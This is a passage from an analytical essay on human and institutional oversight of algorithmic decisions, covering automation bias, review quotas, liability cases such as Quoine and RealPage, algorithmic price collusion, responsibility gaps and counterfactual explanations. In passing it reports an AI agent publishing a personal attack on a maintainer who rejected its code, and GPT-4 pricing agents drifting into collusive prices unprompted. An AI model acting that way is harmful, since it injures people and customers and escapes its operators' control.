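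These differences suggest that reviewers on platforms often do worse than the clinicians did. But a reviewer who can phone a restaurant has information that the fraud model lacks, so she may perform better than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from combining humans and AI in cases like this, where the human was the stronger of the two. The direction of the medical results probably applies to decisions about pay and dismissal, but the percentages do not.

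Hiring is a closer comparison. In *Check the box!*, people used AI to preselect job applicants, and the quality of their decisions depended on how intensively they checked its output. The experiment also provided initial evidence that how the work is organised and how the software is designed both matter.

Human review does not reliably correct discrimination either. Green cites several American studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Introducing risk scores in those courts widened racial gaps in pretrial detention because of how judges used their discretion. These studies concern criminal courts, where judges openly weigh more than the predicted risk, and they do not show that people reviewing decisions about couriers would behave the same way. Still, a deployer who relies on reviewers to remove bias should compare their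 decisions across groups.

A score can also change what a reviewer considers important. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions that Green describes, judges, law students and other participants gave more weight to risk when they saw a risk score, without noticing the change. A platform's reviewer who sees a fraud score first may likewise think more about fraud and less about what the courier would lose.

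### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who approves a wrong decision may have trusted the score, lacked evidence against it, had too little time, or feared the consequences of disagreeing. The approval looks the same in each case, but a warning about automation bias addresses only the first cause.

**Trust in the output.** *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the software didn't point it out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of omission errors among radiologists. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Although the evidence was on the screen, they looked at those cases less often and for a shorter time,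 because they had less reason to search when the software hadn't flagged anything.

Reviewers may lack the independent information they need to correct errors. On the invented courier platform, 20 of the 30 innocent high scorers have faulty location records, and even a reviewer who completely distrusts the score can't tell from those records that they are innocent.

**Time per case.** Suppose she spends seven hours a day, or 420 minutes, on reviews. A quick look at the location record takes two minutes and can reveal the ten errors in which the model misread accurate data. A full check against other evidence takes 20 minutes and can reveal all 30. If she must finish n cases a day, the share she can check fully is

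f = (420/n − 2) / 18.

If the reviewer never makes a mistake and chooses the cases for a full check at random, she corrects on average 10 + 20f of the 30 errors in every 100 cases.

| Cases per day | Average time per case | Share checked fully | Errors corrected per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 minutes | 100% | 30 |
| 50 | 8.4 minutes | 36% | 17 |
| 100 | 4.2 minutes | 12% | 12 |
| 210 | 2 minutes | 0% | 10 |

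Most of the loss comes early, since a flawless reviewer handling 50 cases a day already misses 13 of the 30 errors. Fully checking the 500 demoted couriers as well would bring the total to 600 cases, which would take one reviewer almost 29 working days, or 29 reviewers one day. Management sets the quota, and the reviewer can't make up for it by being more alert.

**Penalties for overriding.** Suppose the platform takes £20 from a reviewer's bonus if a courier she cleared later turns out to be a fraudster, and £5 if a courier she deactivated wins an appeal. Let p be her estimate of the probability that a courier is innocent. Clearing him costs her £20 × (1 − p) on average, and closing his account costs her at most £5 × p. She loses less by clearing him only if p is above 80%. A courier who is probably innocent, at 70%, therefore loses his account even if she judges the evidence perfectly.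 If deactivated couriers rarely appeal, the threshold is higher still.

Green mentions that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This rule makes it easier to agree with the software than to override it. A neutral rule would also require reasons for agreeing with the software.

### Training, interface design and independent first judgments

Training is popular but has limited effect. Green cites research in which training reduced some automation bias, but the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In the knee study, 132 misleading events occurred despite the warnings, which is consistent with this finding.

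According to Green, studies have found that explaining the software's reasoning doesn't improve people's use of its predictions, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong ones. Dratsch has suggested other measures, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), such as displaying the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. His mammogram experiment tested neither. The knee study displayed a confidence level to every clinician, so it couldn't measure what difference this made.

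A more promising method is to have reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, which designers call a cognitive forcing function. Green cites two studies in which such methods improved the decisions people made with software. On the courier platform, the reviewer would read the location log and the restaurant's records, write down "fraud" or "no fraud", and only then open the score. She would still know that every courier in her queue had scored at least 80, so the platform would also need to add unflagged cases to her queue, as the Dutch draft suggests.

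This method uses up some of the time that automation was meant to save. In the knee study, clinicians took 14.0 seconds per scan on their own and 9.4 seconds with the AI's diagnosis. Requiring them to make an unaided diagnosis first would eliminate at least that 4.6-second saving.

Software can also withhold advice where that advice tends to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs for which the system misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They simulated hiding the advice in that range by replacing the clinicians' assisted answers with the answers the same people had given alone, and estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also a simulation, found that withholding advice improved joint performance when the human was better than the software and worsened it when the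 software was better. A deployer therefore has to know which is better before deciding whether to withhold advice.

There is less general evidence for remedies than the number of recommendations suggests. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined existing reviews of the field and found that they mostly recommend remedies without pooling evidence on whether these work, though individual experiments exist.

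### Green's two stages

Institutional oversight is control through prior justification, testing, audit and public approval. Green wants the organisation to prove that reviewers help, starting from the assumption that they don't, but he does not propose to abolish them.

In the first stage, a government agency writes a report that answers two questions. The first is whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses, such as Green's examples of police facial recognition and predictive policing, should be illegal however accurate the software is. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if it has passed rigorous and transparent tests for the task, with a stricter standard when errors do more harm.

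| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with some supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people and software will share the decision, the agency then works out how by testing the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use the system. The laboratory tests are quick and cheap and expose obvious problems. The agency adopts the system only if the results suggest that decisions will improve and that people can do the oversight expected of them. It keeps monitoring afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities, because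 the way people use a system can change.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and can't use the algorithm until the public or an accountable body approves it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to submit a report on any surveillance technology, which the City Council discusses in a public meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and has to show how the final rule responds to them.

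The invented platform could carry out the first stage itself. It could run the score on 600 past cases in which investigators had established the truth. If 400 of the 500 couriers in the lower band turned out to be honest, the platform would have to drop the automatic demotion, since no reviewer checks a case before that penalty applies. For the upper band, it could test its reviewers. Suppose they clear 25 of the 30 innocent couriers when they see only the evidence, but 18 when they also see the score, and catch the same number of fraudsters either way. The platform should then use the score to select cases and hide it from reviewers.

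The second stage is harder to transfer to private companies, which have no equivalent of a city council. The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest by requiring regular evaluations with workers' representatives, but these evaluations examine systems already in use and don't require the representatives' approval.

Gaube and colleagues, who include Johann Laux, make a related proposal that gives the reviewer a more central role. They treat human oversight as one layer of risk management and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An organisation would explicitly assign each oversight task and document who monitors what, with which tools, and how they can intervene. This could expose the gap on the courier platform, where nobody is responsible for the demotions. Unlike Green's second stage, the proposal doesn't give outsiders a vote on whether the system should exist.

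### Objections to institutional oversight

Institutions can approve by rote too. A council that receives 40 technical reports a year may read them no more carefully than a reviewer reads 100 cases a day, and an agency that wants a system has a reason to write a favourable report. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that a regulator applying the AI Act can observe that a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but that this is a poor proxy for her ability to overturn a decision. The same point applies to a file of signed approvals. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

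One advantage of institutional oversight is that critics can check the results of a test with known answers and repeat the test, while a reviewer's attention leaves little trace. This advantage disappears if the agency designs an easy test, so someone independent would have to choose the cases.

Prior approval also can't identify which decisions will be wrong. Tests can only show that errors are rare, as with the thermometer in Coglianese's comparison. Even a system that is right 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and each person affected needs someone who can review their case. Green's table partly addresses this by keeping people in charge where circumstances vary. But it permits almost full automation for decisions that need little discretion, and a faulty record can harm a courier in those decisions too.

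Another objection is that Green would leave the decision to people alone when the evidence is unclear. That is the safer choice only if they decide reasonably well, and he himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. In the knee study, the 15 clinicians without training in sports medicine were right 79.0% of the time alone and 95.5% with the AI system. A slow approval process would have delayed that improvement for their patients. The system would probably have passed Green's tests, but a small organisation might not be able to afford them.

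Green's premises therefore need to be judged separately. The clinicians in the knee study overcame most of the software's errors, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that people can't oversee software. The study fits better with his demand for evidence, because the clinicians' success depended on the task, their access to the scans and perhaps the warnings, and only a test could have established it. The second premise doesn't depend on the first. Green argues that even ideal reviewers would lend legitimacy to a system that is unjust when it works as intended, and would make it harder to oppose. On the courier platform, a flawless review of the 100 highest scores could likewise make the 500 demotions harder to criticize.

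## Whose intention an algorithmic decision expresses

When a layered decision system harms people, every company in the chain may truthfully say that it didn't intend the harm. On the invented courier platform, the supplier wanted to detect fraud and the manager wanted to reduce it. Neither wanted an honest courier with an old phone to lose most of her work. Whether this excuses them depends on what an intention is and who can have one.

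### Aims, group intentions and legal imputation

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. An observer can reason from its physical make-up, from its design, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. Dennett called the third way the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate what its circuits will do, but can predict that it will protect its queen. Similarly, a courier may predict her job offers quite well by assuming the dispatch software "wants" short waiting times.

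Dennett thought that having beliefs and goals amounts to behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing them, and he applied this even to thermostats, in a minimal sense. But being predictable in this way doesn't make something blameworthy. If a thermostat overheats a room, someone should repair it, but nobody has a reason to resent it.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can have intentions of its own. On their account, a group is an agent if it forms views about the world and acts on them to pursue its goals. Its views can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three managers at the courier platform must decide whether to demote couriers automatically. They agree that the rule is justified only if the fraud score is accurate enough and the penalty is mild enough.

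| Manager | Is the score accurate enough? | Is the penalty mild enough? | Should the platform adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each reason and accept the conclusion that follows, the platform adopts a rule that two of the three oppose. List and Pettit argue that nobody can work out an organisation's view on a question just from its members' views on the same question. They don't claim that a collective mind exists apart from the members. They also think an organisation can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

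The law can attribute a state of mind to a company without settling whether the company is an agent in List and Pettit's sense. A company generally counts as knowing what its responsible employees learn in the course of their work. The justification is practical. Without this rule, a company could avoid liability by dividing a task among people who each know very little.

### The argument that nobody intended the outcome

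Suppose that couriers from one ethnic minority use old phones more often than others, so most of the platform's demotions fall on them. Accused of deliberate discrimination, the platform could argue as follows:

- Deliberate discrimination requires intent.
- No person intended this outcome.
- Therefore no deliberate discrimination occurred.

A company accused of collusion (secretly cooperating with competitors) could use the same argument. It assumes that only people's intentions count. If List and Pettit are right, the platform itself might have intended something that no manager intended.

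Even a sound version of the argument would not show that the platform acted lawfully, because some laws apply to a rule's effects regardless of intention. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The courier platform would therefore have to justify its rule even if everyone there had good intentions. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not require diplomas and test scores that disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no proven connection to the job. A presidential order of April 2025 told US agencies to give such cases low priority, but an order can't repeal the statute under which they are brought.

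Effects are less useful against collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. High prices are lawful without an agreement, however much they hurt customers. But companies can make an agreement without anyone intending a particular price. In *Platkin v. RealPage*, a New Jersey case about rent-setting software, Judge Arleo (2026) listed several definitions of joint action from earlier rulings, including "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Companies that knowingly commit to such a scheme can break the law even if software calculates every price.

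The claim that no person intended the outcome is also open to challenge, because somebody chose what the system should achieve. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user of an AI agent has, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose the means. The platform's managers chose to reduce fraud and gave no weight to honest couriers' income. They are responsible for that choice, but they didn't necessarily intend every consequence.

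Known side effects are harder to classify. In English murder law, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if the defendant knew that their actions were virtually certain to cause it. Someone who blows up an aircraft to claim the insurance on its cargo can therefore intend to kill the passengers, even if he would rather they survived. US constitutional law is stricter about what counts as intent to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for government jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators knew that the law would disadvantage women, but the Court required proof that they had passed it "because of" this effect and not merely "in spite of" it.

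Continued use after a warning weakens the platform's defence further. Suppose the manager learns in March that 400 of the 500 demoted couriers are honest and that most of those 400 belong to the minority, but the rule is still in force in September. He can no longer say that the outcome was unforeseen. Under *Feeney*'s test he might still lack discriminatory intent, since he may keep the rule only to save money. But many legal wrongs require only knowledge or recklessness, and a court could treat his refusal to try an equally cheap alternative as evidence of his purpose. The claim that "no person intended this outcome" may therefore be true only in the sense that nobody wanted it, since the manager knowingly accepted it.

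### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered when two parties' software traded without them. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that set its own prices from market data. The programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the program lacked enough data.

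In April 2017, Quoine failed to update part of its systems, and its own program stopped placing orders on the exchange. With few other orders available, the exchange automatically bought ether for some customers at B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

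Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, this defence depended on what B2C2 knew about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened. Because the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the court looked at what the programmer knew or believed from when he wrote it until the trades. He had chosen the fallback price as a precaution and had not expected to profit from other people's mistakes. The court held, by four to one, that Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

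Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. Under the majority's approach, the less a programmer thinks about possible errors, the less knowledge a court can attribute to the company. Lord Mance's approach avoids this weakness.

The majority's test works best when one person wrote the rule that produced the outcome. On the courier platform, the supplier's engineers wrote the scoring software and a manager chose the cut-off, so a court would first have to decide whose knowledge to examine. A programmer's beliefs are also less informative about a system that learns, because its later behaviour depends on data the programmer may never have seen.

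A model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, offers another solution. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user of an automated contracting system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was behaving in an unintended way. A court therefore doesn't need to determine the programmer's intention. It must still decide what the other party knew, which was the difficult question in *Quoine*.

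### The RealPage litigation

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters began suing the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They claimed the landlords had used the software to raise rents together. Unlike Uber, which sets the prices on its own platform, these landlords were supposed to compete with one another.

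The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee illustrated the legal problem in *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (2023) with the example of five fish markets. Each signs a contract with the same fisherman, and all understand that they will sell his trout at 5% above the market price. The fisherman is the hub of a wheel, and his contracts with the markets are the spokes. The understanding among the markets is the rim, and without it there is no agreement between competitors. In the rent cases, written contracts show that each landlord dealt with RealPage. The dispute is about whether the landlords also had an understanding with one another.

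Direct proof of an agreement between competitors is rare. In a case study on RealPage's website, an executive at one landlord said that the landlords were "all technically competitors" but that the software helped them work together. The court considered this significant but not direct evidence, because a reader would still have to infer an unlawful purpose. The renters could instead rely on similar behaviour by the landlords plus at least one further fact that suggested an agreement. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, even when competitors knowingly follow one another's prices.

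The most important further fact for both the Tennessee court and Judge Arleo was that landlords allegedly gave RealPage confidential information, such as actual rents, discounts and occupancy rates, knowing the software would use it to advise their competitors. Suppose sharing this information costs a landlord $10,000 a year, while recommendations based on competitors' data earn it $50,000. Sharing then makes sense only if the landlord expects its competitors to share too. Judge Arleo distinguished several other cases about pricing software, including one about Las Vegas hotels, because they did not involve the same knowing exchange of confidential data.

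The fact that landlords shared their rents supports an inference that they had an understanding, but doesn't prove it. A landlord could reply that it merely wanted a good product, which needs data from many customers, as a traffic app does. That is a reasonable explanation for one landlord's decision, but landlords who share rents compete to sell the same thing, unlike drivers who share their locations.

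The landlords also pointed out that RealPage's prices were only recommendations. But according to New Jersey's complaint, RealPage trained landlords to accept them at least 90% of the time and told them to switch on automatic acceptance. A landlord that wanted to override a price had to explain why in writing, and a RealPage adviser would agree only in exceptional circumstances, such as a recent natural disaster. If this is true, the landlords' staff had little more choice than a token reviewer.

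One landlord, AvalonBay, had a contract that barred RealPage from sharing AvalonBay's data with other landlords or using their data to set AvalonBay's rents. New Jersey claims that AvalonBay exchanged information at user meetings anyway and helped propose changes that would stop the software from recommending lower rents during the pandemic. This would be evidence of intention in the ordinary sense, because it concerns what people said to one another rather than what the software did.

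The judges in these rulings were testing whether a complaint was plausible, so they assumed the allegations were true. The Tennessee court let the main case continue but dismissed a separate complaint about student housing. It noted that the renters would later need evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the landlords had acted independently, which is a harder standard.

Most of the litigation has since ended in settlements. The US Justice Department had accused RealPage and six landlords of agreeing to share sensitive data and align their prices (Federal Register, *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). RealPage settled without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025), and a judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential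 data to recommend rents. The company may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*).

In October 2026 the Tennessee court gave final approval to settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters. The defendants who settled deny all wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Nine states are still suing RealPage in North Carolina, where a court refused to dismiss their case around the end of September, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). None of these settlements or rulings determines whether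 the landlords acted together.

*RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (Monterose, 2026) reports that a federal court has temporarily blocked enforcement of part of a New York law restricting rent-setting software.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The landlords had contracts with a common supplier and gave it their data. Competing sellers might also end up with high prices when each uses its own software and shares nothing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) showed in a simulation that this was possible.

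In its basic version, two simulated companies repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each used Q-learning, a simple method that was already old at the time. The program keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round, the program updates the relevant entry:

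new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × the highest Q in the next situation].

Here π is the profit just earned, the learning rate α sets how much one round changes the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries another at random, less often as time passes. The researchers did not tell the programs to cooperate, and the programs could not exchange messages.

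Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit gain, which is 0 if profits are at the competitive level and 1 if they match those of a monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

With two companies, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. A company that would earn £100 under competition and £200 under monopoly would therefore earn between £170 and £190. High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too, and over several rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. This retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, much as it does in a human cartel.

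The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on their strategies. That would take more than 2,300 years with one price change a day, and about 590 days even with one a minute. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Companies could train their software in a simulation first, but it would then meet real competitors whose software might behave differently.

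Large language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit but gave them no instructions about collusion. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. Small changes to the instructions had large effects on prices, which were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found that language model agents selling several products could divide the market by specialising in different products, without being told to.

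These experiments address the objection about speed, but some doubts about realism remain. The simulated markets had few sellers, stable conditions and no new competitors, and rival sellers often used the same model. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence from a real market. They found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing algorithms. But they had to infer from price patterns which stations used such software, and they could not see how it worked.

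People contribute to these outcomes in a different way from the landlords. A company that tests two sets of instructions and keeps the one that produces higher prices makes a deliberate choice, but that choice does not create an agreement with its competitor. Under US law, the company may generally continue to charge high prices even after it understands why they are high, as long as it acts independently. Warning the company therefore changes little, whereas a warning would undermine the courier platform's excuse. Customers could pay near-monopoly prices without anyone breaking the rule against collusion. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to regulate the software or its effects.

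### Responsibility gaps and many hands

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The manufacturer of a machine that keeps learning can't fully predict what it will do, and its operator may not be able to either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

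The problem of many hands, by contrast, can arise without machine learning. It occurs when a group is responsible for an outcome but nobody can determine each member's share. On the courier platform, a data company sold examples of fraud, engineers built the score, a manager chose the cut-off, and other engineers wrote the dispatch rules. Each can blame the others, and a long algorithmic supply chain makes this easier because the people in it may not know who the others are.

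*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a related problem inside organisations, the "responsibility vacuum". Employees who use decision software often remain responsible for the results, although they had no say in adopting it and may only partly understand it. They also have to decide faster than before.

The employee may then take the blame for a failure that others caused. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. They still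 received much of the blame.

Elish studied a few prominent accidents, so her work doesn't show how often blame is misplaced. The person nearest an accident can also be partly at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of such drivers. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

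### Whether organisations can close the gap

*No One to Blame* argues that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard those involved try. One of the conditions it gives is "nominal responsibility", where the formally responsible person has no authority to intervene. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents. After a volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify who had set up the agent.

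This case supports a weaker claim than Matthias's. A person had set up the agent and could have prevented the attack, so the gap existed because others couldn't find that person. A requirement to register agents under their operators' names would have closed the gap. According to the paper, an arrangement can become accountable if people change it deeply enough. The paper also cites research showing that some organisations benefit from gaps and maintain them.

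Organisations therefore create many of these gaps, but perhaps not all. Suppose the supplier's fraud model learns from new data overnight and starts to treat the signals of a new phone as suspicious. By morning, 50 honest couriers have lost priority. If the supplier had tested the model carefully and nobody could have foreseen the error, it would be unfair to blame an engineer for that first night. Matthias is right about this case. But the platform chose to let each update affect people's income without first testing it on past cases. If the couriers complain and the platform does nothing for a week, the harm after their complaints is foreseeable.

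Even on the first night, the law could make the platform compensate the couriers for lost work without proof of fault, as many legal systems do for defective products. Nobody would be to blame, but the couriers would not bear the cost. Reed and colleagues suggest that the organisation using the system should remain primarily responsible, but that regulators should also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

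A company can't close a responsibility gap just by naming someone as responsible. If the platform declared its reviewer responsible for all 500 demotions, couriers would know whom to blame, but she still couldn't restore anyone's priority. The manager who set the cut-off can change it, so he is a better choice, provided the supplier tells him how often the score is wrong.

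## What an explanation of a layered decision must contain

A courier who asks why she has stopped getting jobs could receive three different answers, all of them true. Each explains something different:

- How the model works in general: gaps in a phone's signal raise the fraud score.
- Why it gave this output: her score is 65 because her phone recorded five gaps.
- Why the organisation acted on it: managers decided that a score of 60 is enough to lower a courier's priority without an investigation, because fraud is expensive.

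Only the last answer is meant to justify the decision. A courier can accept that five gaps produce a score of 65 and still object that nobody should lose work over it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) cites Mireille Hildebrandt's view that data protection law requires companies to justify automated decisions, not to describe how they work.

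| | How the model works | Why it gave this output | Why the organisation acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | Which kinds of data and behaviour count | Her own data, and what would have changed the outcome | The rule, the reason for it and who can change it |
| Reviewer | Its known weaknesses and how often it is wrong | The evidence behind the score | What the score is for and how much weight it deserves |
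| Auditor | Access to the model and its test results | A large sample of outputs | Evidence that the rule does what the organisation claims |

A reviewer needs the underlying evidence because an explanation of the score describes only how the model used that evidence. An auditor needs many cases, but even 500 accurate explanations of individual scores on the invented courier platform would not show that 400 of the demoted couriers were honest.

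### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that he would have received the loan if his income had been €10,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions under the GDPR. The main attraction of such explanations is that the applicant doesn't have to understand the model.

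A computer can find the change by solving

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is an altered version, f_w is the model with its settings w, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from y′, and the distance d is large when x′ is far from x. In practice, the computer solves for x′, increases the weight λ and repeats until the output for x′ is close enough to y′.

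The result depends on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

which adds up the changes in all the inputs k. MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median on that input. If couriers typically differ from the median by two signal gaps and by ten deliveries, removing two gaps counts as the same distance as adding ten deliveries. This measure tends to change only a few inputs, so the explanations are short.

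Wachter and colleagues tested two simpler measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The network predicted below-average results for one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Under the measure that ignored how widely each input varies, the student would have needed a grade average of 5.3 to avoid that prediction, although American averages normally stop at 4. Under the measure that adjusted for this variation, a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4 were enough.

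Both answers also changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that race affected the prediction. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias.

### A true explanation of the wrong layer

A simplified version of the invented platform shows how a counterfactual can be correct and still mislead. Suppose the supplier's software calculates

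fraud score = 40 + 5 × signal gaps,

and the platform demotes couriers who score 60 or more. The dispatch software then gives each courier a ranking value of 100 minus the fraud score, less another 20 if she has been demoted. Only couriers with a value of 50 or more receive offers.

| Signal gaps | Fraud score | Demoted? | Ranking value | Offers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | Yes | 15 | No |
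| 4 | 60 | Yes | 20 | No |
| 3 | 55 | No | 45 | No |
| 2 | 50 | No | 50 | Yes |

A courier with five gaps asks why she was demoted. The platform replies that she would have kept her priority with three gaps, which is the correct counterfactual for the demotion rule. She spends £200 on a newer phone, her gaps fall to three, and the demotion ends. She still gets no offers because her ranking value is only 45. She needed to reduce her gaps to two to get work.

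A complete answer would start from the missing offers and work backwards. She gets no offers because her ranking value of 15 is below the threshold of 50. That value combines a 20-point penalty with a fraud score of 65, which a supplier calculated from five recorded gaps. The answer would also have to explain why the platform counts the same gaps against her twice, and who could change that.

The counterfactual method can handle a chain like this if f represents the whole chain and y′ is the final outcome. Wachter and colleagues contrast the method with explanations from MYCIN, an early program for identifying infections, which cited laboratory findings as reasons but took those findings as given. If software had also determined the findings, a counterfactual search could have covered both steps. On the platform, such a search would return two gaps, but somebody would have to run the supplier's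 and the platform's software together to do it.

Even that answer holds only while everything else stays the same. The courier's acceptance rate may have fallen and triggered another penalty. The platform may also raise the threshold for offers from 50 to 55, so that two gaps are no longer enough. Sometimes the smallest change that would alter the outcome isn't in the person's own data. In the earlier example of batched matching, Ben would have got the job if Carla had been offline, which he could neither know nor influence.

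The formula has another limit. The search holds the settings w fixed, so it finds only changes to the courier's situation that would have altered the outcome, not changes to the rules. Even with five gaps, she would also have received offers if the platform had set the threshold at 15. An explanation that mentions only her gaps is true, but it makes the threshold seem unchangeable when the platform chose it.

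### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the case about the refused phone contract, the credit agency's explanation to the customer did not match what had happened to her. The agency's assessment had led to the refusal, but the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit. It also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

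An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency gave no further explanation, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The customer then went to Vienna's administrative court, whose expert listed what she would need: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year.

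The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held that the agency must make clear which of the customer's data it used and how, even if the calculation is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. If the real assessment differed from the disclosed score, the agency must also explain how it reached the real one.

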